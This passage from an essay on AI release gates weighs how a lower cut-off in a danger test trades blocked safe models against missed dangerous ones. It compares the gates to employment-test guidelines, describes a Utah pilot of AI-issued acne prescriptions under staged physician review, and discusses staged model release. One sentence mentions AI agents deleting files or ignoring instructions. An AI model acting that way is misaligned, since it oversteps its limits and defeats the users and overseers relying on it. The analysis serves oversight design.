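A wide margin works by lowering the cut-off. Suppose the developer lowers it until the test flags 98 per cent of dangerous models and half of the safe ones. The test then restricts about 52 models in 100. If a dangerous release counts as a loss of 100, the total loss falls from 123 to about 62, which is also better than blocking everything. If it counts as a loss of only 20, the total rises from 43 to about 54. The margin is worth having when the loss from a dangerous release is very large compared with the loss from delay. The scores must also be related to the danger, since lowering the cut-off on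 a worthless test only produces more blocks.

The usual worry is that a provisional gate becomes permanent because nobody has a reason to finish the research. The Uniform Guidelines sensibly let an employer keep using a test without full evidence if it already had substantial evidence of validity and, where feasible, was conducting a study that would produce the rest within a reasonable time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). A developer could adopt the same conditions and set a date on which a stricter default replaces the gate. The stricter default matters because a developer that simply dropped the gate on that date would benefit from not doing the study.

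The guidelines may be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office called their validation process "incomprehensible" and wanted courts to presume that standard practices such as aptitude tests are legitimate unless someone proves otherwise. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules (OPM 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

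The legal dispute is about discrimination and does not change what a score can predict, but it does concern who has to produce the evidence. Presuming a test valid until someone proves it wrong would be a poor rule for AI gates that clear models for release. Outsiders usually cannot run an unreleased model without its safeguards, so they could rarely prove the test wrong before the model caused harm.

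### Staged release and the Utah pilot

A developer can also release a system in stages and collect the outcomes as it goes. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot, begun on 5 October, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

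The design addresses several of the problems with a gate. The pilot produces outcomes for the actual use, on real patients, and a mistake with an acne cream is usually reversible. The weekly checks continue after the early stages, so they might catch it if a company update makes the system worse.

Limits of 100 and 500 patients are reasonable for finding common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 patients have no serious problem, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and if the first 500 have none, it could still be about 0.6 per cent. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear among the 500.

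A physician's approval is also an imperfect criterion. If she sees the system's choice before making her own, she may accept a prescription that she would not have written, much as a commander who knew a private's letter grade might have rated him accordingly. Utah could check this by having physicians prescribe independently for some patients and then comparing their prescriptions with the system's. A good record with creams would not justify adding isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects, because that would be a new use. The pilot would have to start again from its first stage.

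AI developers already release some models in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners. Staged release is a good way to learn about accidents, because an agent that deletes files or ignores instructions will probably do so in a partner's office too. It is much less informative about deliberate misuse. The company trusts these partners, so a year without an attack from them is little evidence of what strangers would do with the same model. A developer also cannot wait for a pandemic to learn whether its gate works. For harms of that kind, it has to keep a provisional gate with a wide margin, however well the early stages go.
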